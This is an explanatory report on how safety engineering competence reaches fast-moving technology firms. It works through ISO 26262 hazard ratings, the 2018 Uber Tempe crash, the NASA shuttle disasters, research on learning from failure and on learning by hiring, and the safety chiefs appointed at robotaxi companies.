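# How Safety Engineering Competence Spreads into Fast-Moving Technology Firms

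## What safety engineering competence is and how firms acquire it

Safety engineering is the discipline of finding out how a system could cause harm and then designing, checking and running it so that it does not. Aviation, nuclear power, chemical plants and the military have practised it for decades. Carmakers, software companies and hospitals adopted much of it later. Firms that lacked the discipline have acquired it after an accident, by hiring specialists, by training their own engineers, by working to a technical standard, under pressure from a regulator or a large customer, or through an industry body, though some adopted only its paperwork.

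Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, can acquire safety engineering competence by the same routes. Whether traditional safety engineering suits them is disputed. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that much concern about AI safety rests on a mistaken belief that AI is too new for traditional safety methods and that the field must start from scratch.

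### The basic terms

IEC (2004), the international standards body for electrical technology, defines safety in its basic guide to the subject as freedom from unacceptable risk of injury or damage to health. Someone therefore has to decide what risk is acceptable, and the standards give little guidance on that. Van Eikema Hommes (2016) compared six standards in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, a report for the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). She found that the car industry's standard equates safety with the absence of "unreasonable risk", and she found no further definition of that phrase.

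A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. The IEC's guide uses the example of a machine with a spinning blade under a hinged cover, which workers lift to clean the blade. The hazard is the blade turning while the cover is open, and the harm is an injured hand. Hazard analysis is the systematic search for such states and their causes, done early enough to change the design. For this machine, it might show that the brake must act before the cover has risen 5 millimetres and must stop the blade within one second. A risk assessment then determines how reliable that protection must be, depending on whether a failure would bruise or amputate a hand and whether workers lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month.

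Functional safety is the part of safety engineering that depends on electrical, electronic and software functions working correctly. A heat sensor that cuts the power before an electric motor overheats is an example of functional safety. Better insulation on the motor protects against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it is passive.

System safety takes a wider view, in which accidents come from interactions among technology, people and organisations, and can happen even when every part works as its designers specified. Van Eikema Hommes showed that a standard's definition of a hazard affects which dangers it covers. Under ISO 26262, the car standard, a hazard must come from a malfunction, meaning a departure from the design intent. The US military's MIL-STD-882E counts any condition that could lead to death, injury or damage. Interference between two car systems that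 each work as intended could therefore fall outside the ISO definition. Kroll and colleagues make a similar point about AI, that a model's benchmark score is a property of one component and does not establish that the deployed system is safe.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case for the blade would start from the claim that cleaning is safe, break that claim into the 5 millimetre and one second limits, and include test records and failure data for the switch, the circuit and the brake. A safety management system is a firm's standing arrangements for safety policy, risk assessment, checking and training. It covers all the firm's products and stays in place after any one of them is retired.

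### A worked example: a car that brakes by itself

Engineers working to ISO 26262 rate each dangerous malfunction on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, from E0 (practically never) to E4 (high probability). Controllability is the chance that the driver or others nearby can avoid the harm, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). Together the ratings give an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, which determines how rigorous the rest of development must be.

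For example, a fault in a car's brake computer could trigger unintended full braking at 110 km/h in dense motorway traffic. A truck close behind could hit the car hard enough to kill someone, so severity is S3. Motorway driving is common, so exposure is E4. The car's driver cannot override the computer to release the brakes, and the driver behind has very little time to react, so controllability is C3.

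Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, adds the three numbers as a shortcut for the standard's lookup table. A sum of ten means ASIL D, nine means C, eight means B and seven means A. A lower sum, or a zero on any scale, gives "quality management" (QM), which means ordinary good engineering with no special safety measures. Here the sum is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, the only combination that reaches ASIL D.

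Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, also rated unintended deceleration ASIL D. Working for NHTSA, they drew up 201 driving situations and gave each hazard the highest level that any situation produced, as the standard requires. For comparison, *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists the loss of both rear lights as a typical ASIL A failure, the loss of the brake lights as B, and an airbag that fires without cause as D. It lists unwanted braking under both C and D, depending on the type.

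The level depends on the details of the hazard. Carmakers normally keep their hazard analyses confidential, but Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017) published a complete one, with a written reason for each rating, in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*. Their vehicle is a truck that shields roadworks on the hard shoulder of German motorways. It drives itself at the site, but a human drives it to the site in traffic at up to 90 km/h. For that journey, the analysis assigned a different level to each of three kinds of unwanted braking.

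| What goes wrong on the way to the site | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truck slows to a halt at 4 m/s² | S2 | E4 | C2 | B |
| The truck brakes as hard as it can, with anti-lock working | S2 | E4 | C3 | C |
| The truck brakes as hard as it can, without anti-lock | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |

The team assumed a following vehicle 35 metres behind, a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s². Those figures show why controllability changes between the first two rows. From 90 km/h, the follower needs about 90 metres to stop. If the truck slows at 4 m/s², it stops in 78 metres, and the 35 metre gap leaves the follower more than 20 metres to spare. If the truck brakes as hard as the follower, it stops in 52 metres, and the follower hits it two or three metres before it could have stopped. Severity changes in the last row because the truck can't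 be steered with its wheels locked and may swerve into other vehicles at high speed.

An ASIL D rating then requires a lot of work. From theirs, Becker and colleagues derived the safety goal of preventing unintended deceleration under all operating conditions, and they gave the same rating to the parts that could violate that goal. They derived 198 functional safety requirements for the whole brake system, 91 of them for the control module alone. The module has to test its own memory and its sensors when the car starts and at intervals afterwards. When it detects a dangerous fault, it has to bring the system into a safe state before the fault can cause an accident. Becker and colleagues put the time limit at typically 150 to 250 milliseconds, in which a car at 110 km/h travels between five and eight metres. For a serious fault, the safe state is plain hydraulic braking, with all the electronic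 brake features switched off and a red warning lamp lit. Where engineers add a backup component, they must also check that one power failure cannot disable both the original and the backup.

Schildbach gives the ASIL D target for random hardware failures that would violate a safety goal as 10 per billion hours of operation, compared with 100 for ASIL B and C. At the ASIL D rate, a million cars each driven 400 hours a year would have four such failures annually. Schildbach adds that finished systems usually do far better than the target.

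Software needs different treatment from hardware because its errors come from faulty specifications and coding mistakes, not from wear or random failure. A second version written by an independent team tends to contain the same errors. Testing at the end cannot make up for this, so the standard places much of the burden on the development process. Every program that shares a computer with an ASIL D function must also meet ASIL D, unless the engineers can show that it cannot interfere with that function. They must also assess what errors their software tools could introduce. Schildbach points out that developers of automated vehicles rely heavily on open-source tools and libraries not written to the standard. Schildbach also notes that without a capable driver, controllability will generally be rated C3, which raises the ASILs.

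### The competence of a person and of a firm

The skill in determining an ASIL lies in choosing the three numbers to add, and experts do not always agree on them. For unintended acceleration, one of Becker's analysts rated a motorway situation C2 and another rated it C3. One step of controllability changes the ASIL by a full level, so the higher rating means more engineering hours.

An experiment with language models suggests that rating hazards takes skill beyond using the lookup table. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 real hazard assessments by certified engineers, all about unintended drive force, and asked nine models to reproduce them. The models described plausibly what could go wrong and named the people at risk almost perfectly, but their ratings were poor. The best score for the resulting ASIL, on a measure that gives rare and common levels equal weight, was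 0.261 out of 1. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the share of genuine ASIL cases that they dismissed as needing no special measures from 14.9% to 41.0%. Two human reviewers, after a calibration phase, agreed on about 90% of the annotations. Newer models have since replaced several of the nine, so the scores will date, but the pattern of errors is more instructive. A firm could expect the same fluent descriptions and unreliable ratings from staff who have read the standard but never practised under someone who knows it.

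Personal competence is a trained engineer's ability to find hazards, rate them sensibly and say what would reduce them. A firm is competent when such judgements reliably reach the people who decide on designs, and those people act on them. One can exist without the other. Kroll and colleagues recount that, before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some people in the many teams at NASA and its contractors knew that the rubber seals could fail in the cold, but NASA launched anyway.

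A firm also needs to keep its knowledge when the people who hold it leave. Stolte and colleagues wrote down the reason for each rating, and when they discarded a scenario, they left a gap in the numbering so that later readers could compare versions. Standards also address this need. IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, has requirements on staff competence, documentation, management and independent assessment as well as technical requirements. Under MIL-STD-882E, ordinary design engineers are supposed to weigh the safety of their own choices together with the specialists.

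### Five signs of working adoption

Adoption is working when safety analysis changes a firm's designs and decisions, and superficial when the firm only has the documents, titles or certificates. Five signs that it is working are trained people, hazard analysis that changes designs, someone with authority to stop work, independent checking, and learning from incidents.

Trained staff are the easiest sign of safety engineering competence to count, but the weakest on their own, because a certificate shows only that an engineer attended a course. Practice on real systems alongside someone experienced is stronger evidence, and so is having people with that practice on the design teams.

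Hazard analysis that changes designs is harder to fake, because it leaves two versions of the product to compare. For the roadworks truck, for example, the team's early analysis put a high ASIL on everything that kept the vehicle from straying off the hard shoulder: the sensors that perceive the lane, the control logic and the actuators. The engineers then limited how far the wheels could turn in automated operation, so that a faulty truck would drift into the next lane slowly enough for other drivers to react. The steering limit took over the ASIL D rating, and the requirement to stay behind the lane marking dropped to B. A team can also lower a rating by arguing more cleverly about the same design, but in this case the engineers had added a physical limit.

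Someone with authority to stop is a named person or body that can hold back a release, test or operation on safety grounds, and whose pay and promotion do not depend on the launch date. The best evidence of this authority is whether anyone has ever used it and what happened to them afterwards, since an organisation chart shows little. Kroll and colleagues recommend creating dedicated high-level safety roles, and accepting and rewarding the habitual critics they call "curmudgeons".

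Independent checking is review by people who did not do the work and do not answer to those who did. In the assessments that Wu and colleagues collected, two functional safety engineers reviewed each case separately, and a senior colleague settled any remaining disagreements. Even trained analysts differ by a full level, and an analyst under schedule pressure has a motive to choose the lower level.

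Learning from incidents covers near misses as well as accidents, and other firms' incidents as well as a firm's own. Becker and colleagues searched national crash records, recall notices and car owners' complaints for their study. Such learning shows in changes to a design, a procedure or a hazard list that someone can trace to a particular event.

### Industries that came late

Most industries adopted these methods long after they were developed. In a 1949 standard, the US military coined the term failure mode effects analysis (FMEA) for a method that lists how each part can fail. The IEC published the first part of its general standard for electronic safety functions, IEC 61508 (*Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*), in December 1998. It intended individual industries to adapt the standard.

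| Date | Step | Industries it reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2000 | First edition of IEC 61508 | Any industry with electronic safety functions |
| By May 2004 | First sector standards based on it | Process industries; other sectors in preparation |
| 2010 | Second edition of IEC 61508 | As before |
| November 2011 | First edition of ISO 26262 | Passenger cars up to 3.5 tonnes |
| 2018 | Second edition of ISO 26262 | Adds motorcycles, trucks, buses and trailers |

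Cars thus got their own standard thirteen years after the general one, and ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) added clauses for heavy vehicles seven years after that. Becker and colleagues noted in 2018 that many of the basic vehicle systems then on the road, including brakes that a computer could apply without the driver, had been designed before ISO 26262 existed. The dates show when an industry had an agreed text to work from, but individual firms may have become competent earlier, and many will have done so later or not at all.

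### Why firms adopt, and what they are able to absorb

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three pressures that make organisations in the same field resemble one another, and these bear on how firms take up safety engineering. Coercive pressure comes from the state and from others on whom an organisation depends, such as a large customer that will buy only from suppliers who follow a standard. Imitative pressure (they called it "mimetic") leads managers who do not know what works to copy a firm that looks successful. Professional pressure ("normative" in their terms) comes from engineers who trained in the same places, belong to the same associations and carry the same ideas of proper practice from one employer to the next. None of these pressures depends on whether the practice works, so a firm can adopt a practice in response to all three without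 becoming safer.

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) that a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it depends largely on what the firm already knows. A company with nobody who can judge controllability cannot tell whether a consultant's rating is sound, and may not notice that it needs a rating at all. Confidentiality makes learning from outside even harder in the car industry. Any newcomer can buy ISO 26262, but the worked analyses that show how experienced teams apply it mostly stay inside the firms that made them, which leaves hiring and joint projects as ways to gain access. Cohen and Levinthal also warned that the effect accumulates, because a firm in a fast-moving field that doesn't build some knowledge early may later fail to see the importance of new developments, and so never catch up. On this argument,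 a firm's first few safety engineers are valuable beyond the work they do themselves, because they enable the firm to learn from others.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan, in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), described how an organisation that needs the appearance of a practice more than the practice itself sets up the offices, titles and procedures that outsiders expect. These earn it legitimacy, but it keeps them separate from daily work because following them in earnest would take time or cause conflict. This gap between formal structure and practice is called decoupling, and it can arise without bad faith. Kroll and colleagues describe a version of it in safety work, where people carry out risk management activities as an end in themselves and the activities lose their connection with reducing risk.

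Together, the three ideas explain why a firm can produce a hazard analysis long before it can use one. Outside pressure can arrive within months, for instance after an accident or a new law, but the knowledge needed to respond takes years to build. An inspector who reads only the finished document would have trouble distinguishing it from the analysis of the roadworks truck, in which the engineers went back and limited the vehicle's steering.

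## Accidents as the trigger for change

A serious accident can bring safety engineering into a firm within months. The firm stops operating, outsiders investigate and list the safety roles and procedures it lacked, and managers rebuild the organisation before it resumes operating. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 had this effect on Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, which had grown from 40 to more than 1,000 employees in about three years. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described the crash and its causes in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

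### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's driving system was travelling at about 70 km/h along a lit road. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across it, away from any crosswalk. One operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car's radar detected the woman from about 107 metres away, 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

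| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car |
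| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it had no record of steady movement across the road. It relied instead on the usual goal for that type of object, which for a vehicle or bicycle was to follow its lane. It treated unknown objects, which had no assigned goal, as stationary. The NTSB found that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. The software could have predicted such a crossing from a person's movement only if it had kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

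With 1.2 seconds left, avoiding the collision would have taken harder braking than the software allowed. Uber had capped deceleration at 7 m/s² and jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) at 5 m/s³. Because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, the software delayed braking for one second in such emergencies while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. If braking within the limits still could not prevent a crash when the second ended, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact. In Tempe the alarm came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h, and she died at the scene.

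When the emergency began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. By a rough calculation, immediate braking within the limits would still have led to an impact at about 56 km/h, because with jerk limited to 5 m/s³ a car needs 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s². Uber later raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, which by the same calculation would have reduced the impact speed to below 40 km/h.

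The car also had a backup, Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber switched it off while Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for prioritising competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, repeated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard XC90 either missed the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

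That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, and the NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's drug-impaired decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. People are very poor at watching for failures in a system that rarely fails, and this operator had completed the same route 73 times.

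### A safety team for the car but not for the operation

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log unusual events on a laptop. It then installed a tablet that simplified logging and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The remaining operator had more to do and no colleague to notice if they looked away. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

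At the time of the crash, the unit had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The head of operations also carried out the safety manager's duties, but had no experience in safety management. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* records that the unit had a technical System Safety team, but no equivalent for operations, meaning the way people tested the technology on the road.

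This split was dangerous because the car's design depended on how Uber ran the tests. Delaying braking for a second is defensible only if someone is watching the road and ready to brake. Uber made this less likely by removing one of the two operators, and the manager responsible for judging the risk was also responsible for running the fleet.

The unit's knowledge of pedestrians seems to have stopped at the same boundary. Uber's trainers used motorised dummies to teach operators to look out for people crossing outside crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such people on the road. But the software could not assign these pedestrians the goal of crossing. A hazard analysis that covered the car and its operators together would have had a good chance of exposing the mismatch.

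### Nine months off the road

Uber stopped road testing everywhere the day after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test on 26 March, and Uber closed its Tempe operation in May. It carried out an internal review and hired consultants to examine its safety culture. The consultants recommended a safety management system, a senior manager for operational safety and an up-to-date job description for every position. NTSB investigators also told Uber about problems during their investigation. As a result, Uber did much of the rebuilding before the final accident report. Testing resumed on 20 December 2018 under very different conditions.

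| | March 2018 | December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Maximum speed | 72 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Route | 18 km loop in Tempe, among others | 1.6 km loop near the Pittsburgh headquarters |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off | On |
| Uber's emergency braking | One-second delay, and only to prevent a crash | No delay, and also to soften a crash |
| Object's earlier positions after a change of classification | Discarded | Kept |
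| Checks on operators' attention | Infrequent review of recordings | Camera that alerts operator and supervisor |
| Responsibility for safety | Head of operations, as an extra duty | Separate safety department |

To make Volvo's braking work alongside its own, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and agreed with Volvo on which system would take priority. Once the company made it a priority, it took less than nine months to remove the technical obstacles that had justified switching off a layer of protection. Uber also tested its own fix by running its September 2018 software in a simulation of the crash, a scenario it already knew. The simulated car identified the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

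Uber hired an experienced safety manager to head the new department and an aviation safety specialist to lead operational safety. It moved the operational safety and training teams out of the operations department and made them independent of development and testing. Any employee could now report a concern and request a halt to testing, although this is weaker than the authority to order one.

Uber's changes count as working adoption because they affected the car's design as well as the company's structure. But Uber had demonstrated them only at low speed on a short loop, with little pressure to expand. Its safety management system was still at an early stage in May 2019, when the head of operational safety told the NTSB that it could take four or five years to implement fully.

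### The recommendations and the end of the unit

The NTSB's only recommendation to Uber, in November 2019, was to finish that safety management system. It asked NHTSA, the road safety regulator, to require companies testing automated vehicles to submit safety self-assessments, and to evaluate those assessments. It asked Arizona to require applications that include a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts review the applications before issuing permits. It asked the national association of motor vehicle administrators to urge other states to do the same.

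An accident puts far less pressure on a firm's competitors than on the firm itself. Arizona had not changed its testing requirements since the crash, so other developers could still test there as Uber had. In 2023 a car from Cruise, another robotaxi company, seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco.

Uber's unit did not last long enough to carry out the recommendation. In August 2020 the company promised to publish more safety information, as Laing reported in *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* (2020). Four months later it agreed to hand the unit to Aurora, a self-driving start-up, and to invest $400 million in Aurora. Tech Brew's *Uber Offloads Self-Driving and Flying Taxi Units* (2020) valued the unit at about $4 billion, 45% less than investors had valued it a year earlier. According to Crowe's *Uber sells self-driving unit to Aurora, ending a tumultuous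 era* (2020), 1,200 employees were to move to Aurora, which had 600. Eric Meyhofer, the unit's chief executive, to whom the NTSB (2019) had addressed its recommendation, did not go with them. The safety management system was still more than three years from its planned completion. Uber had laid off the operator along with the rest of the Tempe staff in 2018, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

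The sale meant that whatever competence the crash had created left Uber with the people who held it.

### Do organisations learn from failure?

The Tempe case shows that an accident can change a firm, but larger studies are needed to tell whether this is usual. In *Failing to Learn?*, Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010) studied organisations that launch rockets into orbit, whose failures are frequent and hard to hide. They used logistic regression to estimate how an organisation's past successes and failures affected the chance that its next launch would fail. According to *Making the Most of Failure*, a summary in the magazine strategy+business, the study covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not.

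Madsen and Desai also estimated that, after a year, organisations retained 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. At those rates, half of the lessons from failures would be lost in about six years, and half of the lessons from successes in about eight months.

This result warrants caution. An organisation that fails during a run of bad luck will tend to do better afterwards even if it learns nothing. Organisations that never recover from failure also drop out of the data, which makes the survivors look like good learners. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* proposes improved statistical methods for such studies, applies them to liver transplants and finds no direct evidence of learning from failure. *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures* (Todd, Feast and colleagues, 2024) puts the failure rate of orbital launches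 above 5%, with no significant improvement in fifty years. Individual organisations could still be learning while inexperienced newcomers keep the industry's average failure rate up.

Even when an organisation learns from an accident, the learning may not last. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) proposes that a serious error moves an organisation towards safety and away from other aims, such as efficiency and innovation, and that as memory of the error fades, those aims regain their place and new errors follow. The paper develops this theory from NASA's two space shuttle disasters and tests it on all the pharmaceutical firms that introduced approved drugs in the United States from 1997 to 2004, with results that support it. Eight years of data can show the effect of an error wearing off, but they are too short to follow a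 cycle as long as NASA's.

### Challenger and Columbia

NASA lost the shuttle Challenger in January 1986 and Columbia in February 2003, each with a crew of seven. The commission that investigated Challenger criticised NASA's weak safety organisation and recommended an independent safety office reporting directly to the head of the agency. NASA set one up, redesigned the rocket joint that had failed and did not fly a shuttle again for 32 months. After Columbia broke up, investigators found that the shuttle programme still funded and controlled much of the safety work that was supposed to check it. They also found that managers had been under pressure to meet a fixed date for the International Space Station, and they drew explicit parallels with Challenger.

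The office created after Challenger therefore no longer served much of its purpose. At the average rate Madsen and Desai estimated for forgetting lessons from failures, an organisation would retain about 14% of a lesson after 17 years. That figure is only an illustration, since some lessons, such as a redesigned joint, are built into the hardware. The willingness to delay a launch over an unexplained problem is much easier to lose, because every successful flight makes the caution seem less necessary.

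How quickly a firm responds may also affect how long the lesson lasts. *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors* suggests that a delay in responding to one error changes how well the organisation learns in later cycles. This result comes from a model, and evidence from real organisations is limited. Broekema (2025), in *Conceptualizing Organizational Forgetting in a Crisis Context*, was still trying to encourage research on how organisations forget after crises.

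### Whether near misses can replace accidents

Firms could prevent some deaths if they learned as much from near misses as from accidents. A few months before NASA lost the shuttle Columbia, insulating foam broke off during the launch of Atlantis and damaged one of its booster rockets. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little to investigate. Another shuttle flew safely before foam struck Columbia's wing. The Columbia accident led to a major inquiry and 29 recommendations. In the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai attributed NASA's different responses to its counting the Atlantis flight as a success.

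His study with Madsen found that organisations in general learn little from near misses and small failures. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley offered a reason in a 2008 paper. In their experiments, people who knew that an earlier risk had turned out well became more willing to take it again. People can easily mistake a near miss, which is evidence of danger, for evidence that the safeguards work.

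Uber had warnings of both kinds before Tempe. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, but most were of limited use as warnings because another vehicle had hit the test car in 33 of them. Violations of Uber's phone policy were more informative. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the policy, even though supervisors usually checked the video only after someone reported a possible violation. Uber retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. It treated the violations as individual misconduct, but 18 cases from so few checks suggested that operators in general were struggling to stay attentive. During the same months, Uber removed the second person from its test cars.

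Near misses can partly substitute for accidents as a trigger for change, but only in a firm that already has someone with the skill to interpret them and the authority to act. An accident forces a firm to act even without such a person, so the firms with the least competence are also the most likely to need an accident before they change.

### Harms too large to repeat

A clean record is weak evidence of safety when the harm is rare. Before the crash, Uber's fleet had driven the 18 km Tempe route about 50,000 times, or about 900,000 km in total. By a standard statistical rule, driving that far without a death rules out, with 95% confidence, only fatality rates above about one per 300,000 km. The average for US roads in 2018 was about one death per 140 million km, so the cars could have been more than 400 times as deadly as ordinary traffic without their record on that route showing it.

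Car companies can at least wait for an accident before acting, because they, their regulators and the public can still respond after the first death. The rocket industry had 426 failures to learn from. Nobody can learn this way from a harm so large that the firm, or the society around it, would not recover. Smaller failures are at best a partial substitute, since they may have different causes. The same limitation applies to using AI companies' incidents so far to judge the worst their systems could do. A firm has to find hazards of that size by analysis before anything has gone wrong, when it is under the least pressure to employ people who can do that analysis.

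## Hiring safety specialists

A firm that does not want to wait for an accident can hire people already competent in safety engineering. This is faster than training its own engineers, and it was one of the first things Uber did after the Tempe crash. But specialists bring only part of what made them effective in their last job, and the new employer has to supply the rest.

### What moves with a person

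A specialist's most valuable contribution is tacit judgement, which people acquire by doing the work and can't fully write down. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) argue in *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer* that training and the movement of people are the best ways to transfer such knowledge. In safety engineering, this judgement includes knowing which situations a team is likely to leave out of its hazard analysis and noticing when the argument for a lower ASIL is too clever.

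Specialists also bring methods and contacts. A firm could learn FMEA from a textbook, but someone who has used it on several products knows which steps need the most care. Contacts give a firm people to consult when it has no experts of its own. A former investigator knows what regulators will want to see, and a well-known specialist can persuade others to join. Song and colleagues suggest that experienced recruits can act as gatekeepers who connect their new employer with outside knowledge.

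Safety engineers who move to a start-up do not bring their old authority or budget with them. In an aerospace company, a safety engineer may have to sign before a test can go ahead, and colleagues expect to wait for that signature. The same engineer at a start-up has only the powers the start-up grants. Without a budget, a new safety chief may also have no staff.

Third, specialists don't bring data from their old jobs. Test records, failure rates and incident logs belong to the previous employer, and they describe different products anyway. An aviation specialist knows how to investigate near misses, but can't do so at the new firm until it starts recording them.

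### Evidence from engineers who changed firms

Most research on what firms learn from new employees uses patents, because a patent lists its inventors, their employer and the earlier patents it builds on. Researchers can therefore see when an engineer moved and whether the new employer then began to use the old employer's ideas. Song and colleagues identified 28 semiconductor engineers who had moved from American firms to Korean or Taiwanese ones. The engineers had 72 patents from before the move and 82 from after it. Song and colleagues compared the patents that the engineers cited after moving with similar patents that they did not cite, and concluded that the engineers were building on their former employers' work.

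In a companion study, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, asked when such transfers are more likely. They followed engineers who moved from US firms to firms elsewhere and analysed the patents with negative binomial regression, a statistical method for counts. They found three conditions that made transfer more likely:

- the hiring firm depended less on its own established path of research;
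- the engineer's expertise was distant from the firm's;
- the engineer worked outside the firm's core technology.

The first two conditions favor a young technology firm that hires from aviation or nuclear power, because it has fewer established habits than an old manufacturer and the newcomer knows things that nobody else there knows. The third is a problem because a safety specialist most needs influence over the firm's core technology, which is the driving software at a robotaxi firm and the models at an AI developer. If the finding carries over, such firms will readily accept advice on laboratory safety or vehicle maintenance but be slower to accept it on their main product.

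The second condition seems to conflict with Cohen and Levinthal's argument that firms need some related knowledge before they can absorb more. But the two may be compatible, because a recruit can apply expertise that is new to the firm even if colleagues learn very little of it.

*Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2010) found that hiring an inventor increased a firm's use of that inventor's earlier ideas by about 202%. The study measured how often the firm cited the inventor's earlier patents before and after the hire, and compared the change with that for similar patents whose inventors had not moved. The hiring firm's citations rose from 0.0140 to 0.0396 per patent per year. For a recruit with ten patents, that is a change from one citation every seven years to one every two and a half.

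Recruits citing their own earlier work accounted for almost half of the increase in citations, and inventors who had not collaborated with the recruit accounted for only a third. Singh and Agrawal had expected the recruit's share to shrink as knowledge spread through the firm, but it persisted. A firm that hires one expert may therefore gain little beyond that expert's own work, and may lose most of that if the expert leaves.

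The study also shows why it is hard to attribute later changes at a firm to a hire. The hiring firms had cited their future recruits' patents unusually often even before the move, so they were already interested in those ideas. Comparisons that ignore this overstate the effect of hiring. The same is true of safety chiefs, since a firm that appoints one has often already decided to change. Uber, for example, hired its safety managers while it was already changing its cars and test procedures.

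Whom a firm hires also affects what it learns. *How do prior ties affect learning by hiring?* (Tandon, Ertug and Carnabuci, 2018) uses patents from 1985 to 2000 to study scientists who changed employers in the electronics industry. Some recruits had already patented inventions with people at the hiring firm. The more of these ties a recruit had, the more the firm drew on knowledge it already shared with the recruit, and the less it used the recruit's knowledge that was new to it. A safety chief recruited from the founders' circle will probably fit in quickly, but may bring less knowledge that the firm lacks.

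Patents are an imperfect guide to safety work. A safety specialist's best contribution may be a feature that the firm removed or a launch that it delayed, and neither produces a patent. An inventor's idea also competes on its merits, whereas a safety objection takes someone's time or money. Esade's *Why hiring new talent doesn't always bring new knowledge* describes a modelling study which found that several new hires can send competing signals, and that employees may be learning gradually before the organisation visibly changes. But the model leaves out incentives and power, which matter a lot when the new knowledge is a reason to stop work.

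### Safety chiefs at the robotaxi firms

Robotaxi firms have hired some of the best-known people in American transport safety. Three of the four below had held senior posts at the NTSB or NHTSA, and the fourth, Steve Kenner, came from industry.

| Safety chief | Earlier career | Time at the firm | Visible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Rosekind, Zoox | Head of NHTSA, NTSB board member | From 2017 to at least 2021 | Safety reports in 2018 and 2021 |
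| Nat Beuse, Uber | Led vehicle safety research at NHTSA | About two years, until the sale to Aurora | Published outline of a safety case, 2019 |
| Deborah Hersman, Waymo | Chair of the NTSB | January 2019 to about the end of 2020 | Published safety methods and crash data, 2020 |
| Steve Kenner, Cruise | Safety posts at Ford, Apple, Uber, Aurora and others | February 2024 to February 2025 | Return to testing with human drivers on board |

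Rosekind had the best opportunity to influence a design. Zoox was developing a vehicle with no steering wheel, and he joined more than three years before the company unveiled it. As a scientist, he specialized in human fatigue, which affects how long a person can supervise a test car. Zoox later said that its vehicle had more than 100 safety features that ordinary cars lack, but that count does not show which of them came from a hazard analysis or from Rosekind.

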